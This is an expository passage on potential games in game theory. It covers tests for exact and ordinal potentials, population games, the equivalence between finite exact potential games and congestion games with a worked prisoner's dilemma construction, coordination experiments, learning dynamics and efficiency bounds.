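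Ewerhart proves the general case with a square of side $2\varepsilon$ around the equilibrium. Each player's payoff is flat to first order there, because the player is at a best reply. Moving along a side of the square therefore changes the player's payoff by approximately $2\varepsilon^2$ times their cross-derivative, with a sign that depends on the side. If the two cross-derivatives have opposite signs, the players can go around the square in one direction so that whoever moves gains at all four steps, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

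With three or more players, matching signs are not enough. Suppose all cross-derivatives are positive, but player 1's with respect to player 2 is twice player 2's with respect to player 1, player 2's with respect to player 3 is twice the reverse, and player 3's with respect to player 1 is twice the reverse. The equation with weights then requires $w_2 = 2w_1$, $w_3 = 2w_2$ and $w_1 = 2w_3$. Together these give $w_1 = 8w_1$, which no positive number satisfies. If the cross-derivatives have these ratios at an interior equilibrium, the game has no ordinal potential.

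Among Ewerhart's applications are contests for a prize. Let two people spend $x_1$ and $x_2$ to win it, each with a chance equal to their share of the total spending. If the prize is worth $V_1$ to the first person, that person's payoff is $V_1 x_1/(x_1 + x_2) - x_1$. The cross-derivatives are

$$\frac{V_1(x_1 - x_2)}{(x_1 + x_2)^3} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{V_2(x_2 - x_1)}{(x_1 + x_2)^3},$$

so their signs are opposite whenever the two spend different amounts. If both value the prize equally, they spend the same in equilibrium, both cross-derivatives are zero there, and the condition holds. The game is then a Cournot market with price $V/Q$ and a unit cost of 1, for which Monderer and Shapley's product formula is an ordinal potential. If the prize is worth 18 to one and 9 to the other, they spend 4 and 2 in equilibrium, and the cross-derivatives are 1/6 and −1/12. No ordinal potential exists.

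Ewerhart's conditions can therefore rule out a potential, but in general they cannot establish that one exists. Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials*, add that a modeller has to apply the conditions at an equilibrium, which limits their use. As a partial solution, they propose applying the same strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm, to every player's payoffs and testing the new game for an exact potential. The function preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes, so an exact potential of the new game is an ordinal potential of the original.

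For the Cournot market with any demand curve $F$ and a common unit cost $c$, the logarithm of firm $i$'s profit is

$$\log q_i + \log(F(Q) - c)$$

wherever profits are positive. The first term does not depend on the other firms, and the second is the same for everyone, so the cross-derivatives agree. Adding up gains gives the potential $\sum_i \log q_i + \log(F(Q) - c)$, which is the logarithm of Monderer and Shapley's product.

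Nocke and Schutz apply the method to firms that each set the prices of several products. The logarithm works if the ratio of demand for any two products does not depend on the price of a third, as in several standard models of consumer choice. They also searched for other demand systems that some transformation would turn into an exact potential game, whatever the costs and whichever firm owned which product, and found only a generalised form of linear demand, which needs at most a linear transformation. If no transformation of this kind produces an exact potential, the game may still have an ordinal potential.

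### Continuous populations

In the traffic model of Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, each driver is too small to affect anyone, so summing the gains of individual deviators makes no sense. Sandholm (2001), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, replaces the individual players with the masses of people $x_1, x_2, \dots$ who choose each strategy. Let $F_i(x)$ be the payoff to strategy $i$. A potential is a function $f$ whose derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $F_i$. If payoffs are smooth, it exists if and only if

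$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

for every two strategies. Newcomers who choose $j$ must affect the people who choose $i$ exactly as newcomers who choose $i$ affect the people who choose $j$.

Traffic passes this test because additional drivers on one route slow the drivers on another only on the stretches that both routes use. The delay added per driver is the sum of the slopes of the delays on those stretches, which is the same whichever of the two routes gains the drivers. The potential is minus the sum of integrals that Beckmann and his colleagues minimised.

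If the population has a fixed size, payoffs are undefined when newcomers join. A modeller can extend the payoffs to larger populations in many ways, and one extension may pass the test even if another fails. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, avoids this problem by considering only people who switch strategies and only differences between payoffs.

One of his examples matches people from a single population at random in pairs. Strategy 1 earns 4 against itself and 0 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 3 against strategy 1 and 2 against itself. The payoffs are therefore $4x_1$ and $3x_1 + 2x_2$. Additional users of strategy 1 raise strategy 2's payoff, but additional users of strategy 2 leave strategy 1's payoff alone, so the symmetry condition fails. Yet the function

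$$f = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + x_2^2$$

describes every incentive correctly. When a few people move from strategy 2 to strategy 1, $f$ changes at the rate $x_1 - 2x_2$, which is exactly the difference between the two payoffs.

Every game with one population and two strategies has a potential in this sense, because people can only switch from one strategy to the other or back. With three strategies, a game can fail the test. In rock–paper–scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, rock's payoff falls by 2 for each person who switches from scissors to paper. Paper's payoff falls by 2 for each switch from rock to scissors, and scissors' falls by 2 for each switch from paper to rock. The game has no potential because these three changes add up to −6, and a potential requires them to add up to zero.

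An equilibrium may not even be a local maximum of $f$. In the two-strategy example, people are indifferent when $x_1 = 2/3$, so that state is an equilibrium, but it minimizes $f$. If slightly more than two thirds choose strategy 1, it has a higher payoff than strategy 2, so more people switch to it. In a finite game, a single player moves by a whole step and cannot raise an exact potential by deviating from an equilibrium.

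Suppose a finite game has one population for each role, and one person is drawn at random from each to play it. Sandholm also shows that the resulting population game has a potential if and only if the finite game has one.

### Testing large finite games

If two players have ten strategies each, the four-step test covers 2,025 squares, because each player has 45 pairs of strategies. Yoshiro Hino showed that it is enough to number each player's strategies and check the squares formed by neighbouring ones, of which there are 81 here. Any larger rectangle is made up of these small squares. If we add up the payoff changes round all of them, going in the same direction, each interior side appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only the changes round the outer edge. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, recommends Hino's version in practice because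 it needs little computer memory, whereas building a candidate potential and then checking it requires storing a number for every profile.

The count also shows how special exact potential games are. If $P$ is an exact potential, then $u_i - P$ does not change when $i$ deviates, so each payoff has the form

$$u_i(s) = P(s) + W_i(s_{-i}),$$

where $W_i$ depends only on what the others do. With two players and ten strategies each, one can choose 100 values of $P$ and 10 values of each $W_i$. One of these 120 numbers is redundant, because adding a constant to $P$ and subtracting it from both $W_i$ changes nothing. The exact potential games therefore have 119 dimensions, while all games of this size have 200. The difference is the 81 equations. A game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution fails them with probability 1.

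Sandholm's test uses each player's whole payoff table. For two players, it subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole table. This leaves the part of the payoff that comes from the interaction between the two strategies. The game has an exact potential if and only if this part is the same for both players in every cell.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the row player's entry at (B, B) is 2, its row and column averages are both 1, and the overall average is 0.75, so the interaction part is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = 0.75. Both players' interaction tables contain 0.75 where the players choose the same event and −0.75 where they choose different ones. In matching pennies all the averages are zero, so the interaction tables are the payoff tables themselves, and one player's table is the negative of the other's.

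The potential is the shared interaction table plus a correction for each player. A player's correction is the average payoff of their strategy against an opponent who chooses at random, minus the player's overall average payoff. At (B, S) both people go to their favourite concert, which earns each of them 1 on average against a random opponent, 0.25 more than their overall average. The interaction table's entry there is −0.75, so the potential is $-0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 = -0.25$. The other values are 0.75 at (B, B) and (S, S) and −1.25 at (S, B). All four are the earlier values minus 1.25, which is consistent because an exact potential is unique up to an additive constant.

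With more players, the payoffs split into one component for each subset of players. In each component, the players in the subset are active and the rest in effect choose uniformly at random. An exact potential exists if and only if all the active players have the same payoff in every component, and the potential is the sum of these shared payoffs. Sandholm shows that comparing players two at a time is enough to decide whether a potential exists. Earlier, in 2000, the economist Takashi Ui described exact potential games through sums of this kind and linked them to the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group earns.

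Monderer and Shapley had found their own link between potentials and that rule, building on work by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. In the games they considered, each group $S$ of players can earn $v(S)$, and the players decide independently whether to join. Those who stay out get a fixed amount, and those who join divide what their group earns. Under the Shapley value, each member receives the average, over all orders of arrival, of what they add to the group's earnings when members arrive one at a time. Among efficient rules, which pay out exactly what the group earns, only the Shapley value makes every such game an exact potential game. The four-step test shows why for two players. If they join in turn and then leave in turn, the fixed amounts cancel, and the movers' payoff changes sum to zero only if the difference between their shares equals the difference between what they earn alone.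 If they earn 10 and 4 alone and 20 together, the shares must differ by 6 and add up to 20, so they are 13 and 7. These are the Shapley values, since the first player adds 10 when arriving first and 16 when arriving second. An equal split fails the test because the changes sum to 6.

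## Why every finite game with an exact potential is a congestion game

Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. Two games are isomorphic if they have the same players and each player's strategies in one game can be matched one-to-one with that player's strategies in the other, so that matching profiles give every player the same payoff. A player then gains the same amount from matching deviations in the two games, so their pure equilibria also match.

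The prisoner's dilemma has an exact potential, so the theorem implies that it can be described as two people choosing among shared resources, although its usual story doesn't involve any.

### Splitting the payoffs

If $P$ is an exact potential, player $i$'s payoff is, as before, $P$ plus a remainder that depends only on what the others do:

$$u_i(s) = P(s) + W_i(s_{-i}).$$

Facchini, van Megen and colleagues (1997) characterised potential games in this way in *Congestion Models and Weighted Bayesian Potential Games*. They treat the two terms as two separate games. In a coordination game, all players have the same payoff function. In a dummy game, no player's own choice affects that player's payoff. A game has an exact potential if and only if it is the sum of a coordination game and a dummy game. The prisoner's dilemma splits like this, with the row player's payoff first:

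| Profile | Payoffs | Common part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (D, D) | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | −3, −3 |
| (D, C) | 9, 0 | 3, 3 | 6, −3 |
| (C, D) | 0, 9 | 3, 3 | −3, 6 |
| (C, C) | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

The common part is the potential. Each player's remainder is 6 if the other cooperates and −3 if the other defects. These remainders form the dummy game, in which no player can change their own payoff, so adding it to the coordination game doesn't change the equilibria.

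The split also shows where the dilemma comes from. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating lowers the common part by 1 or 3 and raises the other player's remainder by 9, but only the change in the common part affects the switching player's own payoff.

### Building the resources

We now need only build some resources that contribute the common part of each player's payoff and others that contribute the remainder. The payoff from a resource in a congestion game depends only on how many players use it, so the construction has to encode the players' strategies in the number of users.

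For the common part, we create one resource for each strategy profile $t$. Each player uses it when playing their own strategy in $t$, so all $n$ players use it only if the profile played is $t$. The resource gives each user a payoff of $P(t)$ if it has $n$ users and zero if it has fewer.

For the remainder, create one resource for each player $i$ and each combination $t_{-i}$ of the other players' strategies. Player $i$ always uses this resource, and every other player $j$ uses it unless they play $t_j$, so player $i$ is alone on it exactly when the others play $t_{-i}$. A lone user receives a payoff of $W_i(t_{-i})$ from the resource, and two or more users each receive zero.

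At a profile $s$, player $i$ receives $P(s)$ from the resource for $s$ and $W_i(s_{-i})$ from the resource for $i$ and $s_{-i}$. The player's other resources contribute zero, because those in the first group have too few users and those in the second have too many. The total is $u_i(s)$, so the congestion game is isomorphic to the original one.

*Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives a proof that is easier to follow than Monderer and Shapley's. Kukushkin (2016), in *A universal construction generating potential games*, describes the newer proof as more transparent.

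### The prisoner's dilemma as a congestion game

The construction uses eight resources for the prisoner's dilemma. Four of them, DD, DC, CD and CC, correspond to the four strategy profiles. When both players use one of these, it gives each of them 4, 3, 3 or 0 respectively, and a lone user gets 0. The row player always uses two more, $R_D$ and $R_C$, and the column player always uses the last two, $K_D$ and $K_C$. A lone user gets −3 from $R_D$ or $K_D$ and 6 from $R_C$ or $K_C$. If both players use one of these four resources, each gets 0 from it.

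| Strategy | Resources |
|---|---|
| Row player defects | DD, DC, $R_D$, $R_C$, $K_C$ |
| Row player cooperates | CD, CC, $R_D$, $R_C$, $K_D$ |
| Column player defects | DD, CD, $K_D$, $K_C$, $R_C$ |
| Column player cooperates | DC, CC, $K_D$, $K_C$, $R_D$ |

If both defect, they share DD, $R_C$ and $K_C$, and only DD pays anything to two users. The row player is alone on DC, which pays nothing to a lone user, and on $R_D$, which pays −3. Here is the same calculation for all four profiles:

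| Profile | Shared resource that pays | Row player alone | Column player alone | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D, D) | DD: 4 | $R_D$: −3 | $K_D$: −3 | 1, 1 |
| (D, C) | DC: 3 | $R_C$: 6 | $K_D$: −3 | 9, 0 |
| (C, D) | CD: 3 | $R_D$: −3 | $K_C$: 6 | 0, 9 |
| (C, C) | CC: 0 | $R_C$: 6 | $K_C$: 6 | 6, 6 |

We can also check the construction with Rosenthal's sum, taken here over payoffs instead of costs. The resources $R_D$, $R_C$, $K_D$ and $K_C$ each have at least one user at every profile, so together they always contribute $-3 + 6 - 3 + 6 = 6$. The other four contribute 4, 3, 3 or 0, so the sum is 10, 9, 9 or 6, which is the original potential plus 6.

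### How many resources

The resources are artificial. They come from the payoff table, and one must already know the potential to write down their payoffs. With $n$ players and $m$ strategies each, the construction needs $m^n$ resources for the common part and $n m^{n-1}$ for the remainder. Twenty drivers choosing between two roads play a congestion game with two resources, but the construction would describe the same game with 11,534,336.

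For most games, no construction could use far fewer resources. In a game with twenty players, a resource has twenty payoffs, one for each possible number of users, so $R$ resources have $20R$ payoffs to choose. By the dimension count that Sandholm takes from Monderer and Shapley, the exact potential games with $n = 20$ players and $m = 2$ strategies each form a space of dimension $m^n + nm^{n-1} - 1 = 11{,}534{,}335$. There are only finitely many ways to distribute $R$ resources among the strategies, and each gives a set of games of dimension at most $20R$. If $20R$ is smaller than the dimension of the whole space, the games built from $R$ resources are a negligible part of it. Almost every exact potential game of this size therefore needs at least 576,717 resources.

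### Whether crowding hurts

The word "congestion" suggests that users get in each other's way, but DD gives a payoff of 0 to a lone user and 4 to each of two, so sharing it is an advantage. This might suggest that the theorem depends on allowing such payoffs, and that a stricter definition of congestion would exclude many potential games.

Milchtaich's *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* (2013) shows that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game in which the payoff from using a resource never rises as more players use it. The main step subtracts a constant from the potential, which remains a potential, and adds the same constant to each player's remainder, the difference between that player's payoff and the potential.

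In the prisoner's dilemma, subtracting 4 from the potential and adding it to the remainders is enough to ensure that no resource's payoff rises with the number of users. The resources DD, DC, CD and CC then give 0, −1, −1 and −4 to each of two users, and still give 0 to a lone user. The other resources give a lone user 1 or 10 instead of −3 or 6, and still give two users 0. The players' total payoffs stay the same. At (D, D), for example, each player still gets $0 + 1 = 1$. The same step works for any finite game with an exact potential, because a large enough constant makes every value of the potential negative or zero and every remainder positive or zero.

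The same game can sometimes be written with either falling or rising costs, though modellers usually treat these as different situations. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) associates rising costs with roads and communication networks and falling costs with cost sharing. Consider two firms that can split a set-up cost of 12 for a shared process or each use a process of their own at a cost of 8. The potential, in payoffs, is −18 if both share, −16 if neither does and −20 otherwise. A firm's remainder, its payoff minus the potential, is 12 if the other firm chooses the shared process and 8 if it doesn't. The construction gives four resources that charge each of two users 18, 20, 20 and 16 respectively and a lone user nothing, and four that pay a lone user 12 or 8 and two users nothing. All eight therefore cost each user more when there are two users than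 when there is one. If both firms share, each pays 18 and receives 12, for a net cost of 6, as in the original game.

A second user halves the cost of the process in the original description but never makes any resource better in the new one, although the two games have identical payoffs. Whether a game is about harmful crowding or sharing a bill therefore depends on which resources the modeller has in mind, not on the payoffs alone.

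Costs can also be made nonnegative if we allow payoffs to shift by a constant. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 and 10, every strategy uses exactly five resources. Adding 10 to the cost of each resource, whatever its number of users, makes all the costs nonnegative and lowers every payoff by 50. The players' incentives do not change, but the new game is not strictly isomorphic to the old one, because a payoff of 6 is impossible when all costs are nonnegative.

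Milchtaich also proves that the resources can always be stretches of road. All the players travel from the same start to the same destination, and free one-way links, each open to a single player, connect the stretches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's links first offer two branches, one through DD, DC and $K_C$ and the other through CD, CC and $K_D$. Both branches then continue through $R_D$ and $R_C$. The column player's links join the same stretches into that player's own routes.

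When player $j$ has three or more strategies, having $j$ use a resource unless they play $t_j$ would put the same stretch of road on several of $j$'s branches, and $j$ could switch branches there. Milchtaich avoids this by having $j$ use the resource only when playing $t_j$, with a more complicated payoff formula. These networks can still represent only games with exact potentials, because every player counts as one unit of traffic and faces the same costs. If players can differ in either weight or costs, road networks can represent every finite game, including those without a pure equilibrium.

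### One class for existence proofs

Among finite games, then, finding an exact potential and applying Rosenthal's theorem prove that a pure equilibrium exists in the same cases, although one method may be much easier to apply. If a model has natural resources, Rosenthal's formula gives the potential directly. If it has none, the four-step test is better, since artificial resources add nothing once the potential is known.

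The equivalence extends to weighted potentials, after dividing each player's payoffs by that player's weight, but not to ordinal potentials. The game with strategies T, B, L and R that we used to introduce best replies has an ordinal potential but no exact one, so it is not isomorphic to any congestion game.

Resources that arise naturally in a game, such as roads, are useful when the players lack information. Facchini and colleagues extended Rosenthal's model to this case and proved that the resulting games have potentials and pure equilibria. For example, an accident may have blocked a road, and only some drivers have heard the news. A strategy is now a plan that specifies a route for each thing the driver might hear. If all the drivers agree on the probability of an accident, the average of Rosenthal's $\Phi$ over the two possibilities is an exact potential for their expected costs. When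 one driver changes plan, that driver's cost changes by as much as $\Phi$ does, whether or not there was an accident, so the averages change by the same amount. A set of plans that minimises the average of $\Phi$ is a pure equilibrium.

Every finite exact potential game can also be written as what Kukushkin calls a game with structured utilities. In such a game, each player has a fixed list of resources and chooses only how to use them. All users of a resource get the same payoff from it, which may depend on how each of them uses it. Kukushkin proved in 2007 that a game, finite or infinite, has an exact potential if and only if it can take this form.

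For two players, three resources are enough. Both players use the first, which gives each of them $P + W_1 + W_2$. Each player also has a private resource that subtracts the other player's remainder, which is possible because that remainder depends only on the choice of the resource's owner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared resource gives each player −2 at (D, D), 12 at (C, C) and 6 at the other two profiles. A private resource gives its owner 3 for defecting and −6 for cooperating. Two defectors get $-2 + 3 = 1$ each, and two cooperators get $12 - 6 = 6$ each. If only one player defects, the defector gets $6 + 3 = 9$ and the cooperator gets $6 - 6 = 0$.

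## What the existence proof leaves open: which equilibrium, how good, and how hard to find

The existence proof shows that a profile maximising the potential is an equilibrium. The game may have other equilibria, and the players may settle on one of those. The equilibrium they reach may be bad for all of them, and in a large game they may take a very long time to reach any equilibrium.

### The potential as a prediction

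Monderer and Shapley suggested that the maximisers of an exact potential might predict which of several equilibria people will play. An ordinal potential cannot be used this way, because the same game can have ordinal potentials with different maximisers, as in Rosenthal's network.

The two authors compared the idea with an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each of $n$ players chooses an effort $e_i$ from 1 to 7 and receives

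$$u_i = a \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - b\,e_i$$

plus a constant, with $a > b$. The players are like a team whose least hard-working member determines the output. Nobody gains by working harder than the lowest of the others, and if $b$ is positive, nobody gains by working less than that either. The pure equilibria are therefore the seven profiles in which everyone makes the same effort, and all the players prefer the one with effort 7.

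Game theorists often narrow down a set of equilibria by discarding those that rely on a player being indifferent between actions or that would not survive small mistakes. Crawford (1991) points out in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that this eliminates none of the seven equilibria here, because a player who deviates from any of them strictly loses.

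The exact potential is

$$P = a \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - b \sum_j e_j.$$

When everyone makes the same effort $e$, the potential equals $(a - nb)e$, so it is highest at effort 7 if $a > nb$ and at effort 1 if $a < nb$.

To see why the number of players matters, suppose that everyone is at effort 1 and the players move to effort 7 one at a time. Each of the first $n - 1$ players lowers their own payoff by adding six units of effort, because somebody is still at 1. Only the last player gains from moving. The change in the potential is the sum of these gains and losses, and the total loss grows with $n$.

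In the experiment, $a$ was 20 cents, $b$ was usually 10 cents, and the constant was 60 cents. A player earned \$1.30 if everyone chose 7 and \$0.70 if everyone chose 1, but only \$0.10 for choosing 7 when somebody else chose 1. The treatments and results, as Crawford reports them, were:

| Treatment | Effort with the highest potential | What the subjects did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 players, $b = 0.10$ | 1 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
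| The same players, $b = 0$ | 7 | 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round |
| The same players, $b = 0.10$ again | 1 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round, $b = 0.10$ | All tied | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout, $b = 0.10$ | All tied | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

The potential predicts the results in the large groups but makes no prediction for pairs, because there $a = nb$. Subjects who kept the same partner probably did better because they could influence that partner's later choices.

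Monderer and Shapley cautioned that the match might be a coincidence. Other theories also fit the results for large groups. In Crawford's theory, players learn which efforts have paid well. In a large group, one player's low effort makes low effort best for everyone, so effort 1 is the only stable outcome. Also, $nb$ was either zero or at least seven times $a$ in the treatments, so we cannot tell from them whether behaviour changes near $nb = a$.

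### Experiments that varied the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested the potential's prediction closer to that point. They paired students at random in each of ten rounds. Each student chose an effort between 110 and 170 and received, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus $c$ times their own. They set $c$ to 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in three others. The potential is highest at the highest effort if $nc < 1$ and at the lowest if $nc > 1$, so maximizing it predicts 170 in the first case and 110 in the second.

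At either cost, the best reply to a partner's effort is to match it, so a theory in which players simply move to best replies predicts no difference between the treatments. Average efforts began near the middle of the range in all six sessions and then separated, averaging 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost in the last three rounds.

Efforts moved in the direction the potential predicts but stopped short of the extremes. Goeree and Holt explain this with a "stochastic potential", the expected value of $P$ plus a constant $\mu$ times the entropy of the players' choices. The entropy term favors randomness, so the maximum allows for mistakes. With $\mu = 7.4$, the predicted averages are 154 and 126. They estimated $\mu$ from the same sessions, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

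Games with three players were a better test, because Goeree and Holt kept the same value of $\mu$, though they ran only one session at each cost. At a cost of 1/2, efforts fell close to the predicted average of 129. At a cost of 1/10, the predicted average was 154, but efforts rose to the maximum of 170 and stayed there. The theory also doesn't predict differences between groups. Of the three high-cost sessions with pairs, two ended at averages of 131 and 135 and the third at 112, apparently because players in the third chose lower efforts in the first few rounds.

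People may also care about more than their own earnings. Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, gave subjects a group identity before they played the two-player game with $c = 3/4$. In their model, a player puts weight $\alpha$ on the average payoff of the others and $1 - \alpha$ on their own. The potential becomes

$$P = \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - c(1 - \alpha)\sum_j e_j,$$

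so high effort maximises it if $nc(1 - \alpha) < 1$. With two players and a cost of 3/4, this requires $\alpha$ to exceed 1/3. Subjects with a strong group identity did learn to coordinate on high effort. The potential's prediction therefore depends on what the players want, which an experimenter who sets only the money payoffs does not fully control.

### Noisy choice

Players who care only about their own payoffs have no reason to seek the highest point of $P$. In 1993 the economist Lawrence Blume studied a rule that can nevertheless lead them there. At each step, one player chosen at random reconsiders and picks each strategy $s_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u_i(s_i, s_{-i})}$. If $\beta$ is zero, the choice is uniformly random. If $\beta$ is large, the player nearly always chooses a best reply, and mistakes are rarer the more they lower the player's payoff.

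In a finite game with an exact potential, the share of time that play spends at each profile $s$ in the long run is

$$\pi(s) = \frac{e^{\beta P(s)}}{\sum_t e^{\beta P(t)}}.$$

To check this, take two profiles $s$ and $t$ that differ only in player $i$'s strategy. When $i$ reconsiders, the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$ is $e^{\beta u_i(t)}/Z$, and the probability of moving from $t$ to $s$ is $e^{\beta u_i(s)}/Z$. The denominator $Z$ is the same because the others' strategies are the same. Since $P(t) - P(s) = u_i(t) - u_i(s)$,

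$$e^{\beta P(s)}\, e^{\beta u_i(t)} = e^{\beta P(t)}\, e^{\beta u_i(s)}.$$

Play therefore moves from $s$ to $t$ as often as it moves back, so the shares stay constant. As $\beta$ grows, play is at a maximiser of $P$ almost all of the time.

Rosenthal's network has equilibria with $\Phi = 2$ and $\Phi = 3$. With $\beta = 1$, play is at the first about 70% of the time and at the second about 26%. With $\beta = 5$, it is at the first more than 99% of the time.

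But play can take a very long time to settle into its long-run pattern. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and play starts at the second equilibrium. To leave it, one of the travellers must make a mistake that leaves them worse off by at least 2. This happens about once in every 44,000 revisions, and about half the time the next revisions lead straight back. Making the players more accurate strengthens the long-run prediction, but it also means play takes longer to get there.

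Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, considers large populations in which each player interacts directly with only a few neighbours and always makes a best reply. In symmetric coordination games with two strategies, revising in a random order is enough for the players to coordinate on the risk-dominant strategy. This is the strategy that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either one, and in these games it also maximises the potential.

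### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player assumes that the others will keep choosing strategies with the frequencies seen so far, and plays a best reply. Monderer and Shapley proved that in every finite game with a weighted potential, these frequencies approach the set of equilibria, which includes mixed ones.

The potential explains why. After $t$ rounds, the next round moves each player's frequencies a fraction $1/(t + 1)$ of the way towards their best reply. With an exact potential $P$, the expected value of $P$ under these frequencies rises by about $1/(t + 1)$ times the sum of what each player could gain by a best reply, with an error of order $1/t^2$. If that sum stayed above some positive number, $P$ would grow without limit, because $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$ has no limit. But $P$ is bounded in a finite game, so the sum must come arbitrarily close to zero.

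Chen and Chen list fictitious play among the learning rules that converge to maximisers of the potential, but this claim is too strong. If the travellers in Rosenthal's network start at the equilibrium with $\Phi = 3$, each expects the other to stay put, so neither ever moves.

Even when the frequencies of play approach an equilibrium, actual play may not. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they choose the same concert and 0 otherwise, and they start at different concerts. Each expects the other to repeat their choice, so both switch and miss each other again. Each has now chosen each concert once, which leaves both indifferent. If they return to their first choices, the pattern can repeat forever. They then never meet, although their frequencies converge to one half for each concert, which is the mixed equilibrium.

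### When every equilibrium is a maximum

If every equilibrium maximises the potential, we no longer need to ask which equilibrium will occur. This holds if each player chooses from a closed interval and the potential is smooth and concave, for the same reason as in the lending game. In 1997 Neyman proved the stronger result that every correlated equilibrium of these games is a mixture of potential maximisers. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile at random and tells each player only their own part, and nobody can gain by disobeying.

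If players must choose whole numbers, a game with a concave potential can have an equilibrium that does not maximize the potential. In the Cournot duopoly with a price of $12 - Q$ and no costs, the only equilibrium is for each firm to produce 4. If the firms can produce only whole units, outputs of 5 and 3 are also an equilibrium. The first firm earns 20, and would earn 20 by producing 4 or 18 by producing 6. The second firm earns 12, and would earn 12 by producing 4 or 10 by producing 2. The potential is 47 at outputs of 5 and 3, and 48 when both firms produce 4.

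*Discrete Concavity for Potential Games* (Ui, 2004) gives a condition under which every equilibrium maximises the potential when strategies are whole numbers. The condition applies to every pair of profiles two unit steps apart, such as (5, 3) and (4, 4), and compares them with the profiles one step from both, here (4, 3) and (5, 4). At least one of these intermediate profiles must have a higher potential than the lower of the original pair's potentials, or at least as high a potential if the original two are equal.

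Suppose a walk goes from an equilibrium to any other profile, changing one player's strategy by one unit at a time and always taking the available step with the highest potential. The first step cannot raise the potential, because no player can raise it alone from an equilibrium. If the potential rose later, some profile on the walk would have a potential no higher than the profile before it and lower than the profile after it. The condition excludes this, so no profile on the walk has a higher potential than the equilibrium.

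In the duopoly, (4, 3) and (5, 4) both have a potential of 47, which is not higher than the 47 at (5, 3), so the condition fails. It fails more clearly in Rosenthal's network, where $-\Phi$ is −3 and −2 at the two equilibria and −5 and −6 at the two profiles between them.

### How costly the equilibrium can be

The equilibrium that maximises the potential can be worse for every player than another profile, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the game with the shared set-up cost. Yet in some games the potential also limits how bad things can get. Suppose that each resource $k$ has a fixed cost $F_k$, which its users split equally, as the firms did with their set-up cost. Rosenthal's function is then

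$$\Phi(S) = \sum_{k \text{ in use}} F_k\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{x_k}\right),$$

and the total cost $C(S)$ is the sum of $F_k$ over the resources in use. Write $H(n)$ for the harmonic number $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. Each bracket is at least 1 and at most $H(n)$, so

$$C(S) \le \Phi(S) \le H(n)\,C(S).$$

Let $S^*$ be the profile with the lowest total cost and $\hat S$ the profile with the lowest $\Phi$, which is an equilibrium. Then

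$$C(\hat S) \le \Phi(\hat S) \le \Phi(S^*) \le H(n)\,C(S^*).$$

Some equilibrium therefore costs at most $H(n)$ times the optimum. Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues proved this bound for networks whose users share the cost of building the links. The bound grows slowly, from $H(2) = 1.5$ to about 2.9 for $H(10)$ and about 5.2 for $H(100)$. It also holds for any equilibrium that the players reach by an improvement path from $S^*$, because $\Phi$ falls at every step.

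The bound cannot be much lower. Suppose three people can share a connection that costs 61, or use private connections that cost 60, 30 and 20. If all three share, each pays about 20.33, so the third person leaves to pay 20. The other two then pay 30.50 each, so the second leaves to pay 30. The first would then pay 61 alone, so leaves to pay 60. In the only equilibrium, all three use private connections at a total cost of 110, about 1.8 times the cost of sharing, and $H(3)$ is about 1.83. With $n$ people and private costs in the proportions $1, 1/2, \dots, 1/n$, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to $H(n)$.

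The bound applies only to the best equilibrium. If $n$ people can share either a connection that costs 1 or one that costs $n$, everyone using the expensive one is an equilibrium, because each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone to the cheap one. This equilibrium costs $n$ times the optimum.

A similar argument works when resource $k$ costs each of its $x$ users $\alpha_k x + \gamma_k$, with $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma_k$ nonnegative. Then $\Phi$ lies between half the total cost and the total cost, so the profile that minimises $\Phi$ costs at most twice the optimum. The two drivers who stayed on the first road took 40 minutes in total when they could have taken 31, a ratio of about 1.3.

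### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Checking every profile is impractical in a large congestion game, because the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. The description of the game can still be short, since it lists only the resources, their costs and the players' options. Computer scientists therefore ask whether an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the description's length.

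*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives such an algorithm for networks in which all players travel between the same two points and delays never fall with use. The algorithm replaces each road with $n$ parallel lanes that carry one player each. The first lane has the delay that one user of the road would face, the second has the delay that each of two users would face, and so on. Sending $n$ players through the new network with the least total delay fills each road's fastest lanes first, so that total is the minimum of $\Phi$. Fast algorithms for this kind of flow problem already existed.

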